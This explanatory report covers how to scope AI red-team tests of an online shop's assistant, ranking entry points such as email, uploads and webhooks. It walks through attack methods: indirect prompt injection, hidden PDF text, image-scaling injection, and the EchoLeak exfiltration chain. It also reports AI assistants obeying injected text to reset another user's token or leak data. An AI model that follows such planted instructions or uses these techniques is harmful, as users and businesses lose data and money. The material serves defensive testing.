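# Scoping AI red-team engagements beyond the chat interface: integrations, webhooks, callback URLs and mobile APIs

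## What an AI red team tests and what the scope decides

An AI red team attacks an AI system, with its owner's permission and often with automated tools, to find out how it fails. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. American planners later used red for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams to test classified computer systems. Few people in AI knew the term before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

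An AI system is usually built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies connect these models to mailboxes, databases and payment services, and every connection gives outsiders another way to reach the model or the data behind it. The attack surface is all the points where an outsider can put data into a system or get data or actions out of it. An entry point is a point where outside data comes in. Before a test starts, the owner and the testers agree in writing which points on the attack surface the testers may attack. This written list is the scope, and it determines much of the result in advance, since a red team finds little in places it may not test.

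### One question on its way through a shop's assistant

Suppose an online shop has a support assistant. Customers reach it through a web chat, a mobile app and a support mailbox, and they can upload files, such as a photo of a broken cup. The assistant is connected to a customer database and a payment service that another company runs.

A customer opens the mobile app and types "Where is my order?" The app is the client, the software on the customer's side. It sends the question, along with a token that identifies the logged-in customer, to an API endpoint, an address where a server receives requests from software. The shop's server then assembles the text that the model will read. This text starts with the system prompt, the shop's standing instructions (be polite, discuss only orders, no refunds above 50 euros), followed by the conversation so far, the new question and a list of tools that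 the model may call.

The model cannot open the database itself. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), from the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), states that language models on their own only output text. In this case the text is a request for a tool call, such as an order lookup. Ordinary program code runs the query and returns the order record, which is the tool response. The server adds the record to the earlier text and runs the model again. This time the model outputs a sentence telling the customer that the parcel left the warehouse on Tuesday, and the server sends it to the app.

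An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task, and an integration is a connection through which it reads from or acts in another service. The customer sees only the chat window, but when they ask for a refund there, the model calls a refund tool. Hours later, the payment company reports the outcome through a webhook, an HTTP request that one service sends to another automatically when an event occurs. To receive it, the shop must already have given the payment company a callback URL, an address to which a service can later send a result, a notification or a returning user.

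### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The system prompt, the question, the order record and the incoming email all reach the model as text. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial Intelligence Prompt Injection* warns that a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data unless the application's design enforces the difference. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines a direct injection as a user's own input that changes the model's behaviour in unintended ways, and an indirect injection as content from an external source, such as a website or a file, that does the same.

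In a direct injection, a customer of the shop types into the chat that the refund limit no longer applies. In an indirect injection, a stranger without an account sends an email with hidden instructions and waits for the assistant to read the mailbox. Testers can't try the indirect attack by typing into the chat window, so they have to put their text where the model will read it.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), practitioners ranked prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications for the third year running, although relatively few incidents have been recorded. Attacks may be rare, or victims may not recognise them. OWASP (2026), which publishes the ranking, checked the latest edition against thousands of real incidents. In its announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity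 says that expert opinion and the incident record match most clearly on excessive agency, now third on the list. Excessive agency means that a model has more tools or permissions than its task needs. At the shop, it could let an injected email trigger a payout instead of only a rude reply.

### Three tests of the same assistant

A test of the model sends prompts straight to the language model, bypassing the rest of the shop's system. It would show whether a jailbreak, a wording that defeats the model's safety training, can get it to write insults or dangerous instructions. It would miss the refund by email, because the bare model can't read email or issue refunds. It can also raise false alarms, since a prompt that works on the bare model may be blocked by the shop's input filter.

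To test the application, the team attacks the assistant as customers use it. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide for practitioners, advises testers to send attacks to the system's API rather than directly to the model, so that the test includes the production filters, and to use the same prompts, tools and permissions as in production. This test can reveal the refund by email. But suppose the mobile app has an old endpoint that returns any order whose number appears in the request, without checking that the requester may see it. No prompt will expose this flaw, called broken object-level authorization, because the assistant never uses that endpoint.

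A conventional penetration test, in which specialists try to break in through flaws in software and configuration, would have a good chance of catching the endpoint. It would probably miss the refund by email, because no component breaks in the usual sense. The mailbox accepts a message, the model outputs a well-formed tool call, and the payment service receives a request with the shop's own credentials. OWASP's red-teaming guide contrasts the clear-cut compromises of traditional work, such as a stolen administrator password, with model output, which varies from one run to the next. An instruction that fails nine times may work on the tenth, so testers have to repeat attempts and report success rates.

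Some useful checks don't fit neatly into any one of these tests. OWASP recommends bypassing the model and sending crafted tool calls directly to the code that should validate them. If the shop's 50-euro limit appears only in the system prompt, a call for 500 euros will go through.

### Why testers stay inside the scope

The scope lists what testers may attack, which methods they may use, and what is off limits. The rules of engagement are the agreed times, accounts, limits, contacts and stopping conditions for the test. For the shop, the scope might include the chat and the mailbox but exclude the payment company's servers. The rules might allow refunds of up to one euro, from two test accounts, on weekday mornings.

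A tester who notices something interesting just outside the scope may not simply pursue it. Without permission the work is an intrusion, and the shop can give permission only for what it controls. Its contract with the testers therefore cannot authorize tests of the payment company's servers. OWASP's guide also tells teams to follow existing standards on authorization, logging, the handling of collected data and "deconfliction", which means making sure defenders can tell test traffic from a real attack. If testers go outside the agreed limits, defenders cannot tell the two apart, so the shop's staff may respond to the test as a real attack, or ignore a real attack because they assume it is the test.

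A tester who makes an interesting discovery should therefore stop and ask for a wider scope, and the rules should name someone who can grant it. The usual order of work makes such requests likely. OWASP's newer GenAI Red Teaming Manual, which was open for public comment in July 2026, has eight phases. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, teams set objectives and rules of engagement in the first phase but don't map every point where someone can reach or influence the system until the third. If the shop followed this order literally, it would approve a scope before anyone had listed its webhooks or old mobile endpoints.

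### Microsoft's case for testing whole systems

Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 of the team's operations, which covered over 100 products by October 2024. Some were models on a cloud endpoint and others were complete applications.

They argue that attacks developed against a model alone may not work against the product, because the application around the model changes what can go wrong. Two applications built on the same model can have quite different weaknesses. Testers who ignore the non-AI parts, such as input filters, databases and cloud resources, will likely miss flaws that an attacker could use.

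One of their operations exploited the model and the application together. The team first used prompt injections in a low-resource language, one with little text available for training, to find out which internal Python functions the application had. It then used an indirect injection to generate a script that ran those functions, and executing the script sent private user data out of the system. A test of the model alone might have revealed its weakness in that language, but not the data leak, because there would have been no application functions or user data to expose. The team wrote all the injections by hand. Attacks that compute a harmful input from a model's internal parameters typically need full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not provide.

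This is testimony from people who have done the work many times, and the mechanism they describe is convincing, but it doesn't measure how much model-only testing misses. Measuring that would require running both kinds of test on the same products and counting the findings from each.

The paper also offers a scheme for describing any attack. Applied to the shop, it looks like this:

| Element | Meaning | The refund by email |
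|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test, end to end | The assistant with its mailbox and refund tool |
| Actor | The person whom the testers imitate | A stranger without an account |
| Techniques | The stages and methods of the attack, with the steps to reproduce it | Indirect prompt injection in an email |
| Weakness | Whatever makes the attack possible | The model follows instructions in mail; the refund tool needs no human approval |
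| Impact | The harm that follows | The shop pays the stranger |

Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a similar case, in which an assistant that summarises email reads a scammer's message and then shows its user a malicious link. The actor need not be hostile, since the team also imitates ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. The table ends with impact, but Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting there and working backwards, which is the paper's most useful advice for scoping. If the shop starts from "a stranger receives a refund", it has to ask about every route to that outcome, including uploaded files and a forged message from the payment company, whereas starting from a list of known jailbreaks would probably keep the test in the chat window.

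### OWASP's phases, and a wider idea of red teaming

OWASP's guide divides the work into four phases. In the model phase, testers check the model in isolation for bias and harmful output, and assess its origin and resistance to attack. In the implementation phase, they try to bypass the application's protections, such as filters and the system prompt, and to corrupt the stored documents from which the model draws its answers. The system phase covers the other deployed components, their interactions with the model, and the supply chain. The runtime phase covers people and processes in daily operation, such as an employee who approves every refund the assistant suggests. OWASP expects teams to spread these phases over the life of the product.

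The entry points beyond the chat window are spread across the checklists for these phases. The implementation phase covers restrictions on API access and authentication between services. The system phase gives webhooks and callbacks a single line under remote code execution, and includes third-party integrations under supply chain. Gaps in API authorization come up again in the runtime phase. A company that orders only the model phase gets none of these checks. If it orders all four, its testers will have webhooks on their list but no directions for testing them, because the guide lists techniques and leaves the full methods to later publications.

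Majumdar and colleagues divide red teaming into two levels. Micro-level red teaming examines the model, and macro-level red teaming examines the whole system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. They criticize current practice for concentrating on flaws in models and neglecting interactions among models, users and their surroundings. That criticism does not fit Microsoft's team very well, since the team worked mainly on application security in 2021. But the macro level also covers more than Microsoft's idea of a system, because it begins before there is anything to attack. At inception, a red team would ask whether the shop needs an AI assistant at all, and at design it would ask what could go wrong where the assistant connects to existing services. A penetration tester with a two-week contract cannot do much with the inception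 question. The design question is more useful to the tester, because a refund tool that the shop decides not to connect needs no test later.

### What speaks for testing the model alone

If the shop has built nothing yet and must choose between two models, it can send both the same fixed set of prompts and compare their attack success rates, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. When the supplier releases a new version, the shop can run the set again to see what has changed. OWASP's guide lists these uses, along with speed, among the advantages of automated tools. Complete applications are much harder to compare because each has its own tools, filters and permissions.

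Human testers are also expensive, which limits how many cases they can cover. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the bank Capital One, describes automated attacks in which one model writes an attack, the target responds, an evaluator judges the response, and the attacking model revises its attempt and tries again. OWASP gives the example of a prompt that deserves a flag even though it succeeds only after 15 attempts. Making those attempts against a bare model takes little more than computing time, but against the live shop they could mean 15 emails and several real refunds that somebody has to reverse.

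OWASP warns that a model that passes most of an automated test set may still fail tests outside it. People also have to check the automated verdicts. Purpura and colleagues cite a comparison in which human panels did far better than automated methods at attacks spread over several turns of conversation, though newer tools now target such attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that benchmarks measure harms that somebody has already defined. Model rankings also don't show how safely a shop has connected a model to its other systems, and the safer model can still be connected to the more carelessly built refund tool.

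Model tests are probably most valuable as preparation for the wider test. If a small model cannot decode base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits, Bullwinkel and colleagues would skip attacks that use it. OWASP suggests reusing attacks that worked on the model as test cases for the rest of the system. The shop's testers could send the prompts that worked best against the bare model to the support mailbox.

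## Finding every way into the system

The shop's testers will send prompts to the support mailbox only if they know that the assistant reads it, and perhaps nobody will think to tell them. The developer who connected the mailbox may have left, and the manager who orders the test may know only about the chat window. *LLM Pentesting Checklist* (2026), from the penetration-testing company 7ASecurity, describes chatbots that reach production within weeks and gain a tool or two along the way. The team therefore needs an inventory before it agrees on a scope. Appsecco, another testing company, recommends that the inventory cover prompts, data sources, tools, APIs, user roles and downstream actions, and no single record contains all of these.

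OWASP's red-teaming guide suggests that testers with some inside knowledge may produce more valuable results when a model is deeply integrated into business processes, as the shop's assistant is. The red-teaming guide from Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) accepts that black-box testing, in which testers know nothing about the target beforehand, comes closest to a real attacker's position. But testers may have only two weeks to find the mailbox, which an attacker can spend months looking for.

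### Interviews and architecture diagrams

Interviews take little effort and turn up things nobody wrote down. In cph-sec's *Scoping an Engagement*, a chapter of an online red-teaming handbook, testers talk to business, security, engineering and compliance leads. The chapter suggests asking them which asset is the most critical of those the model protects or can access. A support manager at the shop might mention that the assistant answers email at night, when no staff are on duty. But people forget what a predecessor set up, and few will volunteer a connection they made without approval.

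Japan AISI has testers obtain system and network diagrams and trace how the model's inputs and outputs pass through other components, to find out whether someone who manipulates the output could then attack the rest of the system. The testers also note whether the owner bought each component, adapted it from open-source software or built it, because they can usually examine a commercial service only from outside.

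A diagram shows how someone intended to build the system when they drew it. The shop's diagram may have an arrow from the payment company to the order database without showing that the message includes a free-text field filled in by the customer.

### Source code, API specifications and the tool list

The testers can search the shop's source code for every place that accepts a request, which will reveal API endpoints, upload handlers and webhook receivers missing from the system diagram. They can then search for every place that assembles text for the model to see which entry points feed the assistant. An API specification, a file that describes each endpoint and its parameters, is quicker to read than the code but contains only what developers documented.

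Some connections exist only in settings. If someone in support used an automation service to forward attachments to the assistant, the shop's own code may contain no trace of it. The code can also be misleading because it often includes features that the shop has switched off.

The agent's tool list gives the name, description and parameters of every tool the model may call. Attackers look for this list, according to MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues attack techniques. MITRE's *Tool Definitions* explains that the list can reveal the actions available through an agent, the data sources behind the agent and ways to get data out, such as sending email. An attacker may get the list by asking the agent which tools it has, according to MITRE's *Discover AI Agent Configuration*. The shop's testers should take the list from the code instead, because the model may leave tools out or invent some.

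Even a complete tool list leaves out the inputs. The shop's list would include an order lookup and a refund tool, but it wouldn't show that a new email starts the assistant. MITRE's *Activation Triggers* covers incoming emails, newly added documents and other events that can start an agent. An attacker who knows the trigger can try to start the agent from outside. Testers also need a list of triggers, which they can compile from the code, the automation settings and the people who run the mailbox.

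### Permissions, webhook subscriptions and recorded traffic

OAuth is a standard that lets an account holder authorize one application to act in another service without giving it a password. An administrator of the shop's mail service can usually see a list of the applications authorized this way and what each may do. The assistant may have permission to delete mail even if it only needs to read and answer it. The list shows what the assistant could do if someone gave it another tool. It omits connections that use an API key or a shared password, because those don't go through OAuth.

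The best list of webhooks is often at the sender's end. The payment company's settings page shows which events it reports and to which addresses, and the testers may find a second subscription there that someone set up for the accountants. The page doesn't list callback URLs that the shop's software supplies with individual requests. Those URLs appear only in code or traffic. The page also omits abandoned receivers. When someone deletes a subscription, the payment company stops sending messages, but the shop's address may still accept them from anyone.

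Testers record web and mobile traffic by using the site and the app while a proxy, a program between them and the server, logs each request. The log shows what the software sends, including requests to endpoints missing from the specification. It misses any function that nobody used during the recording, such as a returns form that appears only after Christmas, and any messages between servers, such as the payment webhook.

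Old API versions need a separate search. Some customers never update their apps, so the shop may keep last year's endpoints running after its current app stops using them. Testers can find these endpoints in server logs, archived specifications and old releases of the app. A developer may also have created a test account with no refund limit and forgotten about it. A list of accounts will include it, but testers will have to read the code to discover that it has no limit.

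Comparing the records shows what to ask the developers, such as why the app calls an endpoint that isn't in the specification, or who receives the second copy of each payment message. Some entry points will still turn up after testing begins. Bishop Fox, a security company, defines the scope after talking with the client, then reviews the test plan after about 10% of the fieldwork. At that point the shop can move testing days from the chat to the mailbox if the signed scope includes both.

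### Four questions for each entry point

Testers first need to know who can write to each entry point on the list. Anyone can write to the support mailbox. Customers can write to the customer record, even though it looks internal, because they type their own names and delivery notes into it. OWASP's practitioner guide advises testers to plant their text through access that an attacker would realistically have, such as a ticket comment or an upload to a shared drive. If testers ask a database administrator to insert the text instead, they skip what may be the hardest step for an attacker.

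The inventory records whether content from each entry point reaches the model. A typed question reaches it immediately, but a delivery note may wait for weeks until somebody asks about the order. If the program that receives the payment webhook keeps only the order number and the amount, the message can't carry a prompt injection to the model. The webhook stays in the inventory because a forged message could still mark an unpaid order as paid.

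The third question is whose identity the system then acts under. *LLMs in Applications* (2025), from the security consultancy Include Security, describes a hypothetical support chatbot that can reset a customer's token, a secret key for another service. The system prompt allows users to reset only their own tokens, but the interface behind the chatbot does not check this itself. The chatbot refuses when a user named Eve asks it to reset Bob's token. She then writes that Bob has requested the reset, and the chatbot resets the token and gives her the new one.

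The chatbot could reset anyone's token, and the only restriction was the wording of a prompt. Include Security would prefer a chatbot that only explains how to reset a token. If the chatbot must be able to reset tokens itself, the model should supply only the name of the action, and ordinary code should attach Eve's own login. The request can then affect only her account, whatever she types. The shop could do the same in its chat, where customers have logged in. A stranger's email comes with no login, so the assistant probably answers it using a service account that can open every customer's record.

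Finally, data can leave the system through replies and outgoing emails and, less obviously, through tool calls to other companies and links that the customer's browser opens. Include Security advises developers to treat the model's output as untrusted. If the chat page displays that output without proper encoding, an attacker may be able to run a script in the browser.

Include Security considers what the model can access to be the most important scoping question. It assumes that anyone who can talk to the model can reach whatever the model can reach, which is sensible for planning. Asking this helps identify what could go wrong but not everyone who could cause it, such as a stranger who never opens the chat but emails a mailbox the model reads.

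### Twenty-four pairs of source and outcome

The shop's inventory has six sources: the web chat, the mobile API, email, uploaded files, the customer record and the payment webhook. The testers consider four outcomes: the assistant replies to the person who wrote, sends an email to an address the attacker chose, changes a record or issues a refund. This gives 24 pairs of source and outcome, of which a test through the web chat alone covers four. For each pair, the testers ask whether data from that source can cause that outcome.

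A sixth of the pairs may not carry a sixth of the risk, because a rude reply and a 500-euro refund each count as one pair. The total also depends on how finely the team divides the sources. Counting the subject line, body and attachments of an email separately would raise it to 32 pairs without any change to the assistant.

Some pairs are impossible. At this shop, the payment company's server accepts only a status code in return, so a webhook cannot produce a written reply. The program that receives the webhook also has no access to the refund tool. But an attacker can combine possible pairs to get a refund anyway. For instance, they can forge a payment message to mark an unpaid order as paid, then ask for a refund in the chat, and the shop loses the money.

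Somebody has to confirm, from the code or by a test, that a pair is impossible. OWASP's practitioner guide counts an untested path for incoming documents as a finding in itself and warns against assuming the path is safe. A pair that nobody has examined should therefore appear in the table as unknown.

### Which pairs to test first

Companies that sell tests support Bullwinkel and colleagues' advice to start from impact. HackerOne's *H1 AI Red Teaming (AIRT)* asks clients for their "nightmare scenarios", and Schellman's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024) asks what the worst outcome would be for the client's use of AI. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same model can help with creative writing or summarise patient records, and that far more is at stake with the records. For the shop, the worst outcomes are probably lost money, leaked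 customer data and altered orders.

The testers can then work backwards and ask how easily an attacker could get in and what the assistant's privileges would let that attacker do. OWASP's practitioner guide tells testers to assume that attackers know the published attacks, so an attempt is likely wherever an attacker can write to the model directly. For indirect injection, the likelihood depends on whether the attacker can find the route and get text into it unnoticed. The shop prints its support address on every invoice, so finding that route takes no skill.

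A ranking for the shop might look like this:

| Source | Reply | Send email | Change record | Issue refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web chat | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Mobile API | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Email | High | Medium | High | High |
| Uploaded file | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Customer record | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Payment webhook | Impossible | Low | High | Impossible |

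Email ranks highest because the attacker needs no account and the assistant may have access to every customer's record when it replies. Even a plain reply could disclose another customer's address. In the web chat, the assistant can open only the logged-in customer's record, so a bad reply would mostly just embarrass the company.

The model may handle an uploaded file differently from typed text, even though uploading gives a customer no extra privileges. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that reads images, it usually refused harmful requests in typed text but often complied when they placed the instructions on a picture. Their test concerned illegal content, so it doesn't prove that the shop's assistant would refund a photographed cup, but it is reason enough to test this.

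The payment webhook gets a high rating for changed records until someone confirms that the shop checks who sent each message. A refund limit in the payment code, where no prompt can alter it, would lower every rating in the refund column. These ratings are judgments, and another team might well rate several of the medium ones differently.

The customer record is the hardest row to rank. An injected delivery note stays there and can affect every later conversation about the order. OWASP's practitioner guide lists persistence across sessions as a severity factor, along with how far the agent acts on its own, whether the effect can spread to other agents and whether anyone can undo it. A team that gives persistence more weight would move this row up.

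Testers may not know what an hour of wrong refunds would cost. Japan AISI has technical staff judge whether an attack is feasible and how far it would spread, while developers and risk managers judge the damage to the business. The team then favours attacks that are likely to succeed or would do great harm. If the team decides not to run a high-risk scenario, Japan AISI still wants that scenario in the report. Include Security would also give less testing time to an assistant that can reach little and more to one with wide access.

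A poor choice of tools can undo a careful ranking. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a red team at a bank, where lockpicks help test the doors but look suspicious when the same people try to talk their way past employees. A tool that only types prompts into a chat page will test only the top row of the shop's table.

### What published scoping questionnaires ask

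Companies ordering a test often start with the vendor's questionnaire. Older questionnaires focus mostly on the model. Schellman's six questions from 2024 cover the model's provider, hosting and training, the goals of the test, its place in the wider security programme and the testing method. HackerOne's *H1 LLM Application Pentest* collects eight items, including the number of AI functions, the rate limits and whether the application is open to the public. For its AI red-teaming service, by contrast, HackerOne asks customers to name plugins, backend systems and third-party AI services in the scope.

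The longest list is in *AI pentest scoping playbook*, where a single practitioner, devansh, poses more than 80 questions and recommends a scope document of 10 to 20 pages. The playbook reflects personal views, but it is the only source in this comparison that mentions webhooks or mobile apps.

| Questionnaire | Connected services | Incoming email | Mobile apps | Webhooks and callbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
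| Schellman | Model provider's API only | No | No | No |
| Include Security | Yes | No | No | No |
| HackerOne, application test | Document stores and agents only | No | No | No |
| HackerOne, AI red teaming | Yes | No | No | No |
| cph-sec | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| devansh | Yes | No | As one way to reach the model | Only those that the model can trigger |

The last cell matters for the shop because its payment webhook comes from another company and the model doesn't trigger it, so a truthful answer to devansh's question would leave it out. cph-sec asks about emails and documents as indirect input and about old or deprecated systems, which would bring up the mailbox and perhaps last year's mobile endpoints, but not the webhook. The shop can fill the gap by also asking which outside events start the assistant or change the data it reads, and which of the shop's addresses accept messages from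 other companies' servers.

A short questionnaire can still lead to a thorough test, since good testers ask more once they start, but it can affect which test the client buys. HackerOne offers a smaller add-on test for chat features within existing applications, which seems to describe the shop's assistant. The add-on's six coverage objectives include prompt injection but not excessive agency, the category that covers a refund tool with more power than it needs. HackerOne recommends the full test when model output directly affects how work is carried out, so the shop would need to mention the refund tool to get the right test.

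The mobile app could also go untested if the AI team and the conventional penetration testers each assume the other is testing it. In HackerOne's method for conventional penetration tests, testers follow a separate checklist for each asset in scope, based on web, API and mobile standards. That helps only if the shop has listed the app as an asset.

In February, OWASP (2026) published criteria for choosing AI red-team vendors, partly to help buyers recognise superficial offers that consist only of jailbreaks. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, warning signs include stock jailbreak collections sold as original work and vendors who examine the model's output without testing its tool calls. The criteria also ask for measurements such as the rate of unsafe tool calls. A buyer applying them would probably reject a test that never tried to trigger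 a refund.

The criteria divide AI systems into simple ones, such as customer-facing chatbots, and advanced ones, such as agents that call tools. In *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026), the German testing company usd objects that even a chatbot classed as simple may process sensitive data, connect to internal APIs or trigger actions. The shop's assistant is both a customer-facing chatbot and an agent with a refund tool, so a buyer could easily misclassify it.

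usd also finds that the criteria lack a view of the whole system, including web front ends, mobile apps, backend services and APIs. It sells tests of whole systems and so has a commercial interest in this complaint. Even so, the questionnaires have much the same gap, and a shop that chose its vendor by the criteria would still have to put the mobile app and the payment webhook on the list itself.

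## Uploaded files and incoming email

A photo of a broken cup passes through several programs before the shop's model receives it. The app sends the file to an API endpoint, where the server checks the customer's token and the file's size and stores the file under a new name. The server then has to identify the file type. It can use the file extension, the type that the app declares or the first bytes of the content, and an attacker can make these conflict. The type it settles on determines which parser, a program that decodes a particular format, opens the file. A PDF parser extracts text, an image library decodes the photo and often shrinks it, and a video tool picks out frames. Only the parser's output enters the model's context, the material that the model processes in one run.

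A malformed file may exploit a flaw in the parser, as it would in any other software, and do damage before the model runs. A file can also contain instructions that reach the model even when the parser works as intended. Injected instructions show up in replies and tool calls, but parser flaws show up in network logs and crash reports, so a team that watches only the chat will probably miss the parser flaws.

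### A video file that attacked the parser

Bullwinkel and colleagues found a parser flaw in a video-processing AI application that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a program for converting video and audio. The testers scanned the services behind the application and then crafted an m3u8 file, a playlist that lists the locations of a video's pieces. They uploaded the file and watched the API's responses for details of internal resources.

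The flaw allowed server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send a request to an address of the attacker's choice. A playlist works for this because the program that opens it is designed to fetch something. The server can often reach internal addresses that outsiders cannot, so an attacker might have been able to read internal resources and gain higher privileges. A callback URL supplied by a customer can also cause SSRF, without any file.

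The application's owners updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment with no network access. The update fixed the known flaw, and the isolation limits what an attacker could do with any later flaw.

The attack did not depend on the language model. One case is weak evidence of how common such flaws are in AI applications, but they are easy to check for. The shop's photo-only limit protects it only if the server refuses other files, rather than the app's file picker merely hiding them. Testers can send a playlist that has a photo's file name and refers to a server they control directly to the endpoint, then ask the shop's engineers to check the network logs. An error message in the chat does not rule out the flaw, because the parser may have sent its request before it failed.

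### Text that people don't see

An attacker can hide text in a PDF by making it white on a white page. In a test reported in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025), the tools that extracted text from the PDF file itself included the white text, while character recognition run on an image of the page missed it. The text survived parsing in ChatGPT but not in Gemini.

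*CrackedPDFs* (2026) gives an overview of related methods. Browsers do not display comments in a web page's code, but the comments remain in the raw text. Some fonts display a different character from the one in the underlying text, and some Unicode characters are invisible. All these methods rely on the system reading a version of the document that the user never inspects.

The attacker doesn't need hidden text. A PDF stores a code for each character. The font determines which shape that code draws, and a separate table determines which letter a program extracts. The PDF standard doesn't require the shape and the letter to match, so a receipt could show 20 euros to the shop's employee while the assistant reads 200. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) identified 25 gaps between the visible page and the extracted text, and tested them on 16 sets of PDF-processing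 software and seven commercial language-model services. Every gap worked on at least one set of software, and each service was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of them.

The software that prepared the document mattered more than the model. The same model could receive different text from the same PDF through an official API, a cloud provider and a web chat. In one web chat, the false text appeared only with longer PDFs, perhaps because the service had switched from page images to text extraction. The shop therefore learns little by trying a test file in its model supplier's own chat. It has to test its own upload function with both short and long documents.

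Liu and Ming planted harmless false claims rather than instructions, so their results show what the models received, but not whether a model would obey an instruction hidden in the same way. An attack on the shop could work without an instruction if a receipt showed a false amount.

### Instructions that appear when an image shrinks

To shrink an image, software computes each pixel of the small version from several pixels of the large one. Bicubic interpolation, a common method, uses 16 neighbouring pixels and weights some more heavily than others. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) explains how an attacker can adjust the most heavily weighted pixels in the dark parts of a picture so that the large version looks harmless but readable text appears in the small one.

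The security company's researchers demonstrated the attack on these products and interfaces:

- Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool
- Vertex AI Studio with a Gemini model behind it
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's API, which they called through a separate command-line program
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI product from another company

They describe a data leak in detail only for Gemini CLI. A user uploaded the picture, and the instructions in it triggered tool calls that sent the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker's email address. The tools came from Zapier, an automation service, and the default configuration approved every call without asking the user. Gemini CLI showed no preview of the image, and Vertex AI Studio showed the large version, so neither let the user see what the model received.

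A single attack image won't work on every product, because image libraries implement the same scaling method differently. The researchers used test patterns such as checkerboards to find out which method and implementation each product used. The shop's testers can look in the code instead. The abstract of a follow-up talk at Black Hat Europe, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), adds audio conversion to the processing steps that attackers may be able to use.

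Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. This would be awkward for the shop, since ordinary phone photos are large. If an application must change an image, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user the changed version. It also recommends having users confirm sensitive tool calls.

A preview would not help much at the shop, because a dishonest customer has nobody to deceive and can write the instruction openly on the photo. Hiding the instruction matters when an employee looks at the file first, or when an honest customer passes on a picture from a stranger. Testers should use the scaling attack in those two cases and plain writing on a photo in the rest.

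### How an email reaches the model

An email to the shop passes through the mail server and a spam filter before reaching the mailbox. A program then converts it to text, which may include earlier messages quoted below the new one. Attachments go through the same kinds of parser as uploads. The email can reach the model when someone asks for a summary, when a search function retrieves it to help answer another question, or when its arrival starts an agent. Text in a customer record or another tool response can carry instructions to the model in the same way.

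The effect of a prompt injection in an email can depend on where the user asks for a summary. *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, by the security company Permiso, compares three places where users can ask Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an email: the Summarize button in Outlook, the Copilot pane beside the message, and Copilot in Teams. Copilot refused when the injection was obvious. When the testers put the instructions in a longer and more natural email, the Summarize button gave mixed results, and responses in the pane were usually still cautious. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to produce a normal summary with the attacker's text at the end.

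That text could look like a security alert with a link. In some tests, the link also contained content from recent Teams messages, which would have leaked if the user had clicked it. Microsoft finished patching the flaw in March 2026. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), a public vulnerability database entry, lists Copilot's Android app as affected and records no exploitation.

Permiso observed differences between the interfaces but gives no success rates. The differences are still reason enough to name each interface in the scope, instead of just "Copilot" or "the assistant".

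### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could get data out of an organisation by sending an employee a single email. The flaw is known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes an email that researchers got past Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts by writing it as ordinary instructions to the employee, with no mention of AI or Copilot. Retrieval systems often split documents into pieces and look for the pieces closest in meaning to a question. The researchers therefore made the email long, repeating their instructions under headings such as onboarding and leave of absence, so that questions on many topics would bring it up.

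Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the instructions directed it to put the most sensitive information in its context into the address of an image. Copilot normally removed external links from its answers, but this protection missed links and images written in an alternative notation. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, the request carried the data. A further protection allowed images only from approved addresses. One of those addresses belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, and the researchers used it to pass the data to their own server.

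Nobody had to click, because browsers load images automatically, but somebody did have to use Copilot. The threat model in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) assumes that the employee asks Copilot something at least occasionally. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, writes that Copilot scans mail in the background, which suggests that the email could start the attack by itself. Ravia's account of retrieval is more consistent with the need for a question. Testers who send such an email therefore also need to ask the everyday questions that an employee would ask, or they could wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

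The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any documents it had fetched for the employee. According to Ravia, no setting available to a customer's administrators could have prevented it.

Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May and completed the fix on its own servers that month. Customers did not have to do anything. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Goldman that five months was a very long time to fix such a flaw, and that it took that long partly because the right teams at Microsoft had to be involved and have the problem explained to them. Public accounts give few details of the fix. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips the alternative links and embedded images from incoming external content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict its use of external messages.

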